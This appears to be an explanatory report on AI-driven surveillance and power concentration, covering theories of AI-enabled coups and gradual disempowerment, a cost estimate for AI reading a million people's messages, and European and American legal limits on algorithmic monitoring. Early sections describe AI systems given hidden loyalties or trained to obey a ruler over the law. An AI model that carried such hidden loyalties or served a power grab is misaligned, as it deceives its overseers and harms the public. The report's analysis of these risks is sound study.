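Even if all four predictions held, they would mainly describe who loses power. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions for the extreme case. AI must enable one person or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Surveillance can help with the second and third conditions. But a government that runs a surveillance system today had power before it adopted the system, so current systems provide little evidence about how a new group might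 acquire power.

### Theories based on AI labour

Large projects need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that AI could remove this need and let a few people do things that most others would refuse to help with. The article describes three ways a small group could then come to make all the important decisions.

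The most direct route is a power grab. Hadshar has also written about AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. A head of state might train military AI to obey him instead of the law. An AI company's leader might build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later buys, or a foreign power might hack those systems. The plotters might not need to automate a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

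Economic forces could have a similar effect without a coup. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. Workers without jobs could not strike. One company or country might also grow so fast that it came to own most of the world's wealth, though Hadshar considers this speculative.

In the third route, epistemic interference, people lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. For example, powerful groups might hide what their AI can do, or people might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. This route is closest to unequal monitoring, since it also involves one side knowing much more than the other. Hadshar worries most about the three routes combined, because wealth can buy political influence and control of information can hide a power grab.

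*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. According to the paper, this need encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, elections might continue while citizens' wishes mattered less and less. Competition would push governments to replace people with AI, since a country that kept people in these jobs could fall behind its rivals.

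Oil states offer a rough test of the economic part of this argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar estimated that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. It may have remained one because its democratic institutions were already strong or because it depends less on oil. Only the first explanation would be encouraging for other democracies, and there are too few cases here to tell which is right.

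*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises theories of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. If automation left millions of people poor and angry, the resulting unrest could disrupt the investment and electricity supplies that AI companies need.

In all of these theories, the important question is whose orders the AI follows, and it matters little that London's police scan faces more often in Croydon than in Bromley. The theories also concern systems much more capable than those in most of the cases described so far. Hadshar said in the interview that if AI stopped improving, extreme concentration of power would not be a great worry. Today's monitoring can therefore do little to confirm or refute these theories.

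### What it costs to read a million people's messages

Monitoring offers a way to measure how much human labour AI can replace. By 1988 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the archive that holds its files. East Germany had 16 million people, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so the Stasi had about one staff member or collaborator for every 57 inhabitants.

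Suppose a government wanted a current AI model to read everything that a million people write to one another for a year. The estimate below assumes that:

- each person sends 50 texts, chat messages and emails a day, and the model reads each message once;
- the average message is 40 tokens long, where a token is a piece of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word;
- the model reads each person's messages in one daily batch, along with 500 tokens of instructions;
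- it produces 100 tokens per batch, including any reasoning, which is enough for a risk score and a brief explanation;
- the government already has the messages in readable form and pays list prices.

That makes 365 million batches a year, with 912.5 billion input tokens and 36.5 billion output tokens. Google Cloud charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, when the customer can wait for the results. From December 2026, its standard rates for the much more capable Gemini 4 Argon are $4 and $20.

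| Model | Reading | Writing | Total per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $136,875 | $45,625 | $182,500 | $0.18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $3,650,000 | $730,000 | $4,380,000 | $4.38 |

People would need much longer, about six minutes to read each batch of about 1,500 words at 250 words a minute. At 1,600 working hours a year, the job would take about 23,000 full-time readers, which is more than the Stasi's staff and informers combined per million inhabitants.

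The message volumes are guesses, but even ten times as many messages would raise the small model's bill to only about $1.2 million. The estimate leaves out phone calls, pictures, storage and engineers' pay. It also leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages, which could be very high if people use encrypted apps. Google might refuse to serve a government for this purpose, but the government could run a model on its own computers.

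People would still have to check the model's flags, because it would make mistakes. If it flagged one batch in 1,000 and an investigator spent ten minutes on each flag, the government would need about 38 full-time investigators. If it flagged one in 100, the government would need 380. Most of the people flagged might still be harmless because of the base-rate problem, but a government that didn't mind harassing harmless people could skip the checks.

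Cameras cost more to monitor. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* estimates that processing footage from all 100 million cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the cost to $300 million within two years.

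Governments also hold plenty of information they have never had the staff to read. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Software could start reading them all without any new law or sensor.

### When people refuse

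Large surveillance organisations were expensive and depended on people who could refuse orders or leak them. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), which Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a personal capacity, gives the example of a tax agency staffed by AI. Its leaders could order audits of their political enemies. A human auditor who follows the news might notice what the targets had in common, but an AI agent that handles a single case might not, even if its makers had trained it to refuse improper orders.

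Refusal seems to have been a real but unreliable check in the past. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) describes how the Romanian army refused to keep using force against protesters in December 1989. Within three days soldiers had arrested the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and a military court then condemned him to death. Patel notes that East German border guards also declined to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall that year. But the Stasi had grown every year until then, with the help of hundreds of thousands of people. Refusal seems to matter most in a crisis, when soldiers and officials can see that others may refuse too.

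Reading is the part of the Stasi's work that AI can most easily take over. But Stasi officers also broke into flats, intimidated dissidents and disrupted opposition groups, and informers could report conversations that nobody had written down. In Xinjiang, software listed suspects, but officials had to detain them. Until machines can make arrests, a government will need police willing to make them, although better information lets it use a smaller, more carefully chosen force.

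A useful warning sign would therefore be a fall in the number of people whose cooperation an order requires. If a tax agency replaced 1,000 auditors with software that three officials could instruct, power would become more concentrated even if the agency audited the same taxpayers, and none of the surveys of monitoring would detect the change.

### Why rulers watch their own side

Dictatorships are the strongest counterexample to the idea that monitoring starts at the bottom. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and established how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders, such as ministers and army officers, removed 205 of the 303, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

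A ruler who knew these figures would worry more about generals than about cleaners. As Barak notes, the Soviet KGB repeatedly purged its own ranks to ensure loyalty. Cheap AI would make it easier to act on such suspicion. At the prices above, Gemini 4 Argon could read the messages of 10,000 senior officials and officers for about $44,000 a year.

But Svolik counted successful removals, which do not measure every threat. Successful uprisings may be rare because dictators already spend so much on preventing them. That is consistent with the Chinese research on facial recognition, which found that unrest started less easily where police had bought more of the technology. A ruler who stopped watching the public because of Svolik's figures could soon face more uprisings.

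Today's pattern would therefore only partly reverse. Senior people would be monitored more, but ordinary people would not be monitored less, because at 18 cents a person the ruler could afford to monitor both. Everyone except the ruler would have fewer ways to challenge decisions made about them. Even a high-ranking general in a dictatorship may have no independent court to appeal to if software flags them as disloyal.

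Monitoring a dictator's allies could also remove one of the few checks on him. In Svolik's theory, the allies restrain a dictator by threatening to replace him. The threat works only if they can see when he tries to take more than his share of power. Formal bodies with regular meetings and fixed rules, such as China's Politburo Standing Committee, help them see this. If the dictator could read his allies' messages while they could not read his, he could stop a plot before it formed, and they would find it harder to catch him breaking an agreement.

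Svolik calls rulers who have escaped this check "established autocrats", and their inner circles rarely remove them. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising toppled Muammar Gaddafi. Intense monitoring of the elite may therefore be a stage on the way to one-person rule. This stage is risky because allies who learn that the ruler is watching them have a reason to act first.

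Stead and Hobbs describe a further step, in which AI replaces the ruling coalition and carries out a leader's wishes directly. The leader would then have fewer generals and ministers to fear, but would still need people to train, update and secure the AI. Those engineers could give it hidden loyalties, so they might become the most closely watched people in the country. This suggests extending the prediction about recourse to say that organisations monitor people who are cheap to watch and unable to object, and that insecure rulers also monitor anyone who could replace them.

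### Why power might stay dispersed

Extreme concentration of power is far from certain, and Hadshar lists several reasons why power might remain distributed. Automated AI research might speed up progress only a little, so no developer could get far ahead of the others. Strong competition could give ordinary customers access to good models. People who want to seize power might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them.

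The most persuasive reason is that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now, so voters, courts, rival companies and other governments would have reasons to resist. Hadshar replies that events might be too fast or too confusing for them to coordinate. That is plausible for a sudden coup but less so for a slow economic change, which would give people many chances to notice falling wages or weaker elections.

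AI could also help people scrutinise the powerful. Barak argues that it can expand oversight as well as surveillance. On a smaller scale, Complex Systems notes that AI is unusually good at writing the kind of letter that gets a bank to fix a customer's problem. Better help with complaints would give people better recourse without a change in the law.

The same cost estimate applies to checking how police use surveillance. American police ran more than 12 million searches of Flock's number-plate network in the period that the digital rights group EFF examined. If each entry takes 100 tokens to read, including a share of the instructions, and 10 tokens to classify, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could check the stated reason for every search for about $330. It would probably have flagged the searches for which an officer in Virginia repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason.

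Patel doubts that citizens will gain as much as governments, because AI multiplies the assets and authority people already have, and governments start with a monopoly on force. Hadshar expects AI to make finding the truth easier for everyone but thinks the powerful will benefit more, since they have more data and computing power. For a job that costs $330, access to data matters far more than computing power. EFF needed the search logs to study Flock, just as journalists needed a supervisor's data to test Sweden's welfare model. As reading records becomes almost free, the power to withhold them or force their release will matter more.

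## Legal limits on monitoring

European law limits algorithmic monitoring much more than American law does, but some of its strongest rules have not yet taken effect. In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk workplace, welfare and police systems to December 2027, and only four of its 27 members met this month's deadline for giving platform workers new rights. European and American lawmakers rely heavily on human review, which often does little unless reviewers have the time, information and freedom to disagree with the software. Police, migration and security agencies have the widest exemptions.

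### Outright bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose. Its first bans have applied since February 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not rely solely on a profile or personality traits when using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

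The bans are narrow. An employer can still use software to rate the mood of workers' emails, because the ban on inferring emotions covers only systems that use biometric data. Police can still map where crime is likely and score individuals if the score supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. National authorities enforce the bans, but some governments were late in setting up these authorities. Anyone can complain to them, though the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

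California limits some of the same practices under laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 1 October 2026. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) reports that the laws restrict AI tools that monitor workers in restrooms, recognise their emotions or collect signals from their brains and nerves.

### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

Courts can also stop a system that no statute bans by name. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit and tax fraud. When a city or agency requested a project, usually in a particular neighbourhood, the software linked records from several public bodies. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, housing, education and debts. A risk model flagged people whose records matched supposed signs of fraud, analysts at the ministry checked the flags, and the names went to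 the agencies involved. Risk reports could stay on file for up to two years.

Civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people whose records it processed could check how it worked. Nobody told those people that the system had processed their records. The judges also saw a risk of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

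The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The court faulted SyRI's secrecy and weak safeguards but did not outlaw risk scores in general. Rotterdam kept using its own fraud model until 2021. Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that officials had kept matching data on residents of poor neighbourhoods under another programme. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". It lets certain partnerships of public bodies pool data to fight crime and fraud.

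### Telling people they are monitored

The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, has required organisations since 2018 to tell people what data they collect about them and why. Data protection authorities can investigate and fine those that don't. Yet only about half of the monitored employees in the AIM-WORK survey said their employer had explicitly told them they were being monitored. Some may have signed a notice and forgotten it, in which case the notice did little to inform them.

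The European Court of Human Rights has treated notice of monitoring as important but not essential. In 2017 it found that Romania had failed to protect Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer whose employer read his private messages without first telling him how extensive its monitoring was. In 2019 it accepted a Spanish supermarket's use of hidden cameras for ten days because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft.

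Since 2022, New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor phones, email or internet use. The state attorney general can fine employers up to $500 for a first offence. An employer can comply by giving a general warning that it may monitor any communication at any time, without explaining how it scores workers or what happens if they score badly.

Notice requirements are also the main difference between California's 2026 laws and a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. Both included a ban on relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. The 2025 bill would have required employers to tell workers in writing about automated decision systems, and Newsom objected that this would cover "even the most innocuous tools". The 2026 laws require notice when AI causes a mass lay-off, relocation or termination. A separate bill that would have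 made employers disclose their use of AI died in committee, according to Tech Times UK.

California's privacy regulations will fill part of this gap. From January 2027, larger businesses must notify workers before using technology that replaces, or largely replaces, human judgment in decisions such as pay and dismissal. Employers will not have to give this notice if their managers seriously consider each recommendation the technology makes.

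### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand that a human look at the decision, and a law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards.

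Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organization can try to avoid it by saying that someone else makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, made this argument after a lender refused a loan to a woman to whom it had given a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a welfare agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score. But the ruling left open whether a score that only triggers an investigation affects someone seriously enough for the rule to apply.

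In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated decisions about workers. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had removed some permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest fine under European privacy law.

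Uber has stopped the practice, so the law did eventually change how the company treats drivers. But *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the violations took place between 2018 and 2022, that Uber has appealed, and that three earlier Dutch fines against it are also unresolved. The fine does not by itself repay a driver who lost income in 2018.

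The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps. Only a human may suspend or dismiss them, and platforms must explain how their automated systems judge performance. Workers can ask for a review of an important decision, and the platform must answer within two weeks. These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees. The directive also makes employee status easier to claim by presuming that workers are employees if the platform controls their work.

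A directive takes effect mainly through national laws. Until a government passes one, a courier generally cannot use the directive against a private company in court. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

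The Court of Justice can fine governments that are late to implement EU law, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in protecting whistleblowers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some countries plan to use the new laws to weaken existing protections. Subcontracting is another weak point, because a rider may take orders from a platform's app while a small intermediary is the legal employer. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) therefore supports a ban on subcontracted labour in German food delivery.

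Benefit claimants in the United States have had a similar protection since 1988. When a federal benefit programme matches its records against another agency's, it generally may not cut a payment until someone has independently verified the match and the claimant has had a chance to contest it. Such a rule would have prohibited Australia's Robodebt scheme, which treated a mismatch as proof of a debt.

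### Whether human reviewers change decisions

A right to human review gives people little protection if the reviewer approves everything. Starting in 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to government figures published by the digital rights group Panoptykon. Clerks had little time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors.

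Before the Dutch fine, several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam over dismissals for alleged fraud. Uber replied that staff in Kraków had reviewed their cases. A lower court accepted this, but in 2023 the appeals court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20 before they decide whether to investigate. A fault once made the software show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although they didn't know about the fault. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later found that staff roughly halved the racial gap in the county's investigations that the software alone would have produced.

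The Allegheny staff had information that the software lacked, including what the caller had just told them. Michigan's reviewers, who overturned 93% of the automated fraud findings they looked at, could also start again from the evidence. An officer who compares two similar faces on a screen may have nothing to add to the software's result. The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The Allegheny results suggest that his conclusion is too pessimistic for some jobs, but it fits the Polish figures well.

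Reviews after the punishment can also reverse many decisions. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Those workers had already lost access to the app, which is a good reason to require a review before deactivation.

A regulator cannot judge reviewers only by how often they disagree with the software. Reviewers who reject 1% of flags could be right every time if 1% of flags are false, but if 80% are false, they are approving most of the errors. An agency could test whether reviewers catch errors by adding cases with known answers to their workload, as happened by accident with the Allegheny fault.

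### Access to data and reasons

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of their data and, for automated decisions covered by Article 22, "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can complain to a data protection authority or go to court if they don't get it.

In 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case against the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the firm must explain in plain terms which data it used and how, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The firm could, for example, show how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's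 interest in an explanation.

An Austrian court can look at a secret formula and decide how much of it the customer needs to see. That is better than what the teachers in Houston got, because their judge would not have made the software company reveal its method. But each person must know that a score exists, ask about it and perhaps sue. People also cannot tell from their own files that a model flags women more often than men, so individual access would not have exposed the bias in Sweden's welfare model.

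### Duties on the organisations that use the systems

The AI Act also places duties on those who supply and use "high-risk" systems. These include AI that monitors or evaluates workers, decides who gets public benefits, or helps police assess suspects. Suppliers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use them must keep logs and assign competent staff to oversee them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and public bodies must first assess its effects on people's rights.

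These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the fields most relevant here. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics, employment, migration and essential services among them. The stated reasons were the risk of much higher costs and delays in setting up national authorities and preparing technical standards. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

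Systems already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every copy of the same model. A warehouse could therefore buy monitoring software in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and nobody would have to bring it up to the new standard. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

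The same amendment makes it easier to look for discrimination. To check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, an agency needs data on ethnicity, which privacy law usually forbids it to use. Suppliers and users of AI may now process such data to detect and correct bias if they have no other effective way, and must delete the data afterwards. The amendment does not require organisations that use the systems to do this, so an agency can still choose not to check.

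### Software that is not AI

Even after the duties begin, they may not cover most workplace monitoring. Stan reports the OECD's warning that most of the tools in its employer survey are not AI and may therefore fall outside laws written for AI. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and excludes those that only follow rules written entirely by people. The Act does not apply if a manager programs a scanner system to flag anyone who picks fewer than 100 items an hour, but it probably does if the software learns from past records whom to flag, even though the worker may lose the same bonus in both cases.

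One solution is to regulate the practice, whatever technology is used. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to give workers a written description of any quota, and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. Workers who think a quota broke these rules can ask for data on their own work speed. In 2024, the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers.

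General employment law can also limit monitoring, and courts can apply it without deciding whether the software is intelligent. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking system was discriminatory because it reduced riders' access to shifts after an absence, even if they had been ill or on strike.

The European Commission may propose a rule of this kind for all workplaces in its planned Quality Jobs Act. According to Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to ban the monitoring of union activity, guarantee independent human review and require employers to suspend harmful systems. They also point out that an employer can fully comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets.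 Any proposal would need the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, so it would not protect anyone soon.

### American federal and state law

The United States has no general federal law on monitoring at work. A 1986 law restricts the interception of communications but lets employers monitor their own systems with workers' consent or, in many cases, for business reasons. Regulators tried to extend other laws to newer practices. In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board proposed limiting monitoring that could deter workers from organising, and in 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that credit-reporting law gives workers rights over scores that employers buy from outside firms. The Trump administration withdrew both in 2025.

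Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas have narrower laws than California's, according to Tech Times UK. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has forbidden uses that have a discriminatory effect. Texas forbids AI only when someone intends to discriminate with it, and intent is much harder to prove than effect. An unusually strong older law in Illinois also lets workers sue an employer that collects their fingerprints or face scans without written consent.

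In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing more of them.

### The costs of regulation

Businesses complain that these rules are expensive and slow useful technology. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, excluding human oversight and compliance checks. Five years later, the EU's legislators acknowledged in the amendment that the burden was heavier than expected. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed the problem without fixing it.

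The complaint is fair about the missing standards, because a small firm can't easily comply with requirements that nobody has spelled out. It is a weaker argument against regulating monitoring at all. Most European firms in the OECD survey used software to manage workers, so Europe's stricter laws have not kept the technology out. Few used it to punish people, which is roughly the outcome the laws are meant to produce. The survey does not show how many products vendors never built because of regulation.

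Human review can also take less staff time than it sounds. In the earlier example of 100,000 benefit claimants, the software flagged 6,100 people, most of them wrongly. Spending half an hour on each case would take about 3,050 hours a year, or the work of two full-time staff. A check that short would not catch every error, but it could clear many people before anyone stopped their payments.

### Exemptions for police, borders and national security

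The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers police and migration authorities, with exceptions. For example, they can use live facial recognition in public places to find missing people, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. That is stricter than the practice in London, where a senior police officer decides. Britain has promised a specific law but has not yet passed one.

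Under other exceptions, migrants and suspects get less protection than employees. The table compares how the Act treats four groups. Where the Act allows emotion recognition, the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027.

| Person monitored | Emotion recognition from face or voice | Entry in the EU's register of high-risk systems | Deadline for older systems that nobody redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|
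| Employee of a private firm | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Public | None |
| Benefit claimant | Allowed | Public | August 2030 |
| Police suspect | Allowed | Hidden from the public | August 2030 |
| Asylum seeker | Allowed | Hidden from the public | August 2030, or the end of 2030 for the EU's large migration databases |

An employer may not use AI to judge from a worker's voice whether the worker is nervous, but a border agency may use it on an asylum seeker, who has far more to lose. American law has similar gaps. A 1988 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors but exempts government agencies. The Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies share personal records, protects only citizens and permanent residents. So when the government began searching civilian records for people to deport, immigrants without legal status had to rely on other laws,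 such as those that keep tax records confidential.

Security agencies have good reasons for some secrecy, since a suspect who learns of an investigation may flee or destroy evidence. But that does not justify hiding from the public that a border agency uses a particular system.

The law is therefore often weakest where people have the least recourse, and it sometimes exposes them to more monitoring, as Britain's 2025 fraud Act did for benefit claimants. Platform workers are a partial exception. They have little job security, but the EU has given them more detailed rights against algorithms than ordinary employees have, at least on paper. Courts have also narrowed some security exemptions. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments ordering phone companies to keep everyone's records could not escape EU privacy law by invoking national security. It allowed such orders only for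 a limited time, under independent review, and in response to a serious and genuine threat.

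## Bargaining, audits and public exposure as checks

Legal rights do little for people who lack the time or money to use them. Unions, auditors, journalists and city councils can act for many people at once, and they have helped to end several monitoring systems, though usually only after the systems had been in use for years. Checks that rely on organisations to report on themselves, such as public registers and New York City's audits of hiring software, have worked less well.

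### What union contracts require

A union contract can give workers some control over monitoring, as well as knowledge of it, because it can forbid practices that the law allows. For example, the 2023 contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union bans cameras that point at the driver. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025 to find out how common such protections are.

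About 38% of members said their contract had at least one requirement on electronic monitoring or automated tracking, and 42% did not know. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the true share could be from 38% to 80%. The most common requirement, reported by 23% of members, was that employers tell workers before introducing a tool. 18% said employers had to explain how they would use the data, and 12% said workers could correct it. Few members reported three or more requirements in one contract.

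Union members in retail and manufacturing were among the least likely to report any contract requirements on monitoring, although workers in those industries report above-average monitoring. But Black and Hispanic members were more likely than White members to report protections, so bargaining may partly offset their greater exposure to monitoring. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most have no such contract.

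Unions that prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have won a requirement, as were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions. Both differences remained after adjusting for industry, union and members' characteristics. Surprisingly, members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported protections more often (51%) than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36%).

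Members who reported such protections were also more likely to say they understood how tracking affected their job and had a say over technology. This may be partly because active members know more about both their contracts and their employers' tools. Still, about a quarter of members said they understood the tools but disagreed that they had meaningful input.

### Why unionised workers report more monitoring

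American union members report more monitoring than non-members. Employer size may explain part of the difference, but Hertel-Fernandez suggests that contracts requiring notice may also make members more aware of monitoring. Non-members monitored by the same software might not know about it.

Employers may also monitor more when workers have representatives. *Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 21,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use digital monitoring. In many countries, staff gain a right to representatives once a workplace reaches a certain size. Workplaces just above and below that size should be similar in other ways, so the researchers also compared these. The results suggested that representation itself increased the use of monitoring.

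Their explanation is that workers resist monitoring less when representatives can limit its use for discipline. That would fit the American finding that union members are more likely than others to think their employer monitors them for health and safety. It also means the number of monitoring tools in a workplace is a poor measure of how well a union protects its members.

### Consultation in three German firms

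German employers generally need the agreement of the works council, a body elected by staff, before they introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides. At Deutsche Telekom, management and the group works council have negotiated agreements on digital technology since 2016 (Haipeter et al., 2024). Management agreed to consult the council before buying new systems and to set out its digital plans for the next two years.

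*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD paper (Milanez, 2025), tested consultation in a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed in ways that affected productivity and job quality. They agreed on a version that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

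The result is encouraging, but it rests on participants' own judgement of a simulation and does not show what would happen over months of real production. German managers know that a works council can block a system, so they may compromise more readily than managers who only have to consult. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and that bargaining should cover its design. TUAC cites evidence from Nordic countries suggesting that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions.

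### Drivers who pooled their data

Workers without a strong union can sometimes use privacy law to get information their employer does not want to share. In 2020 British drivers began suing Uber and its ride-hailing rival Ola in Amsterdam for their personal data and an explanation of how the companies' software used it. The first court ordered the companies to hand over some of the data. But campaigners complained that drivers had to prove they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand an explanation, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

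In April 2023, the appeals court went much further and ruled that companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had to tell dismissed drivers which factors had counted against them and how much weight each carried, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, the drivers' union.

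Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 over its treatment of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. More than three years after the litigation began, the drivers were still trying to get the information they had won a right to.

Drivers' data became more useful when they pooled it. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and Datta (2025) worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. They compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. After the change, pay fell, Uber took a larger cut, drivers waited longer for jobs, and the gap between the best- and worst-paid drivers widened.

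A single driver could not have found these patterns. But the drivers were not a random sample, and a comparison over time cannot fully separate the algorithm's effect from other changes, such as more drivers competing for work.

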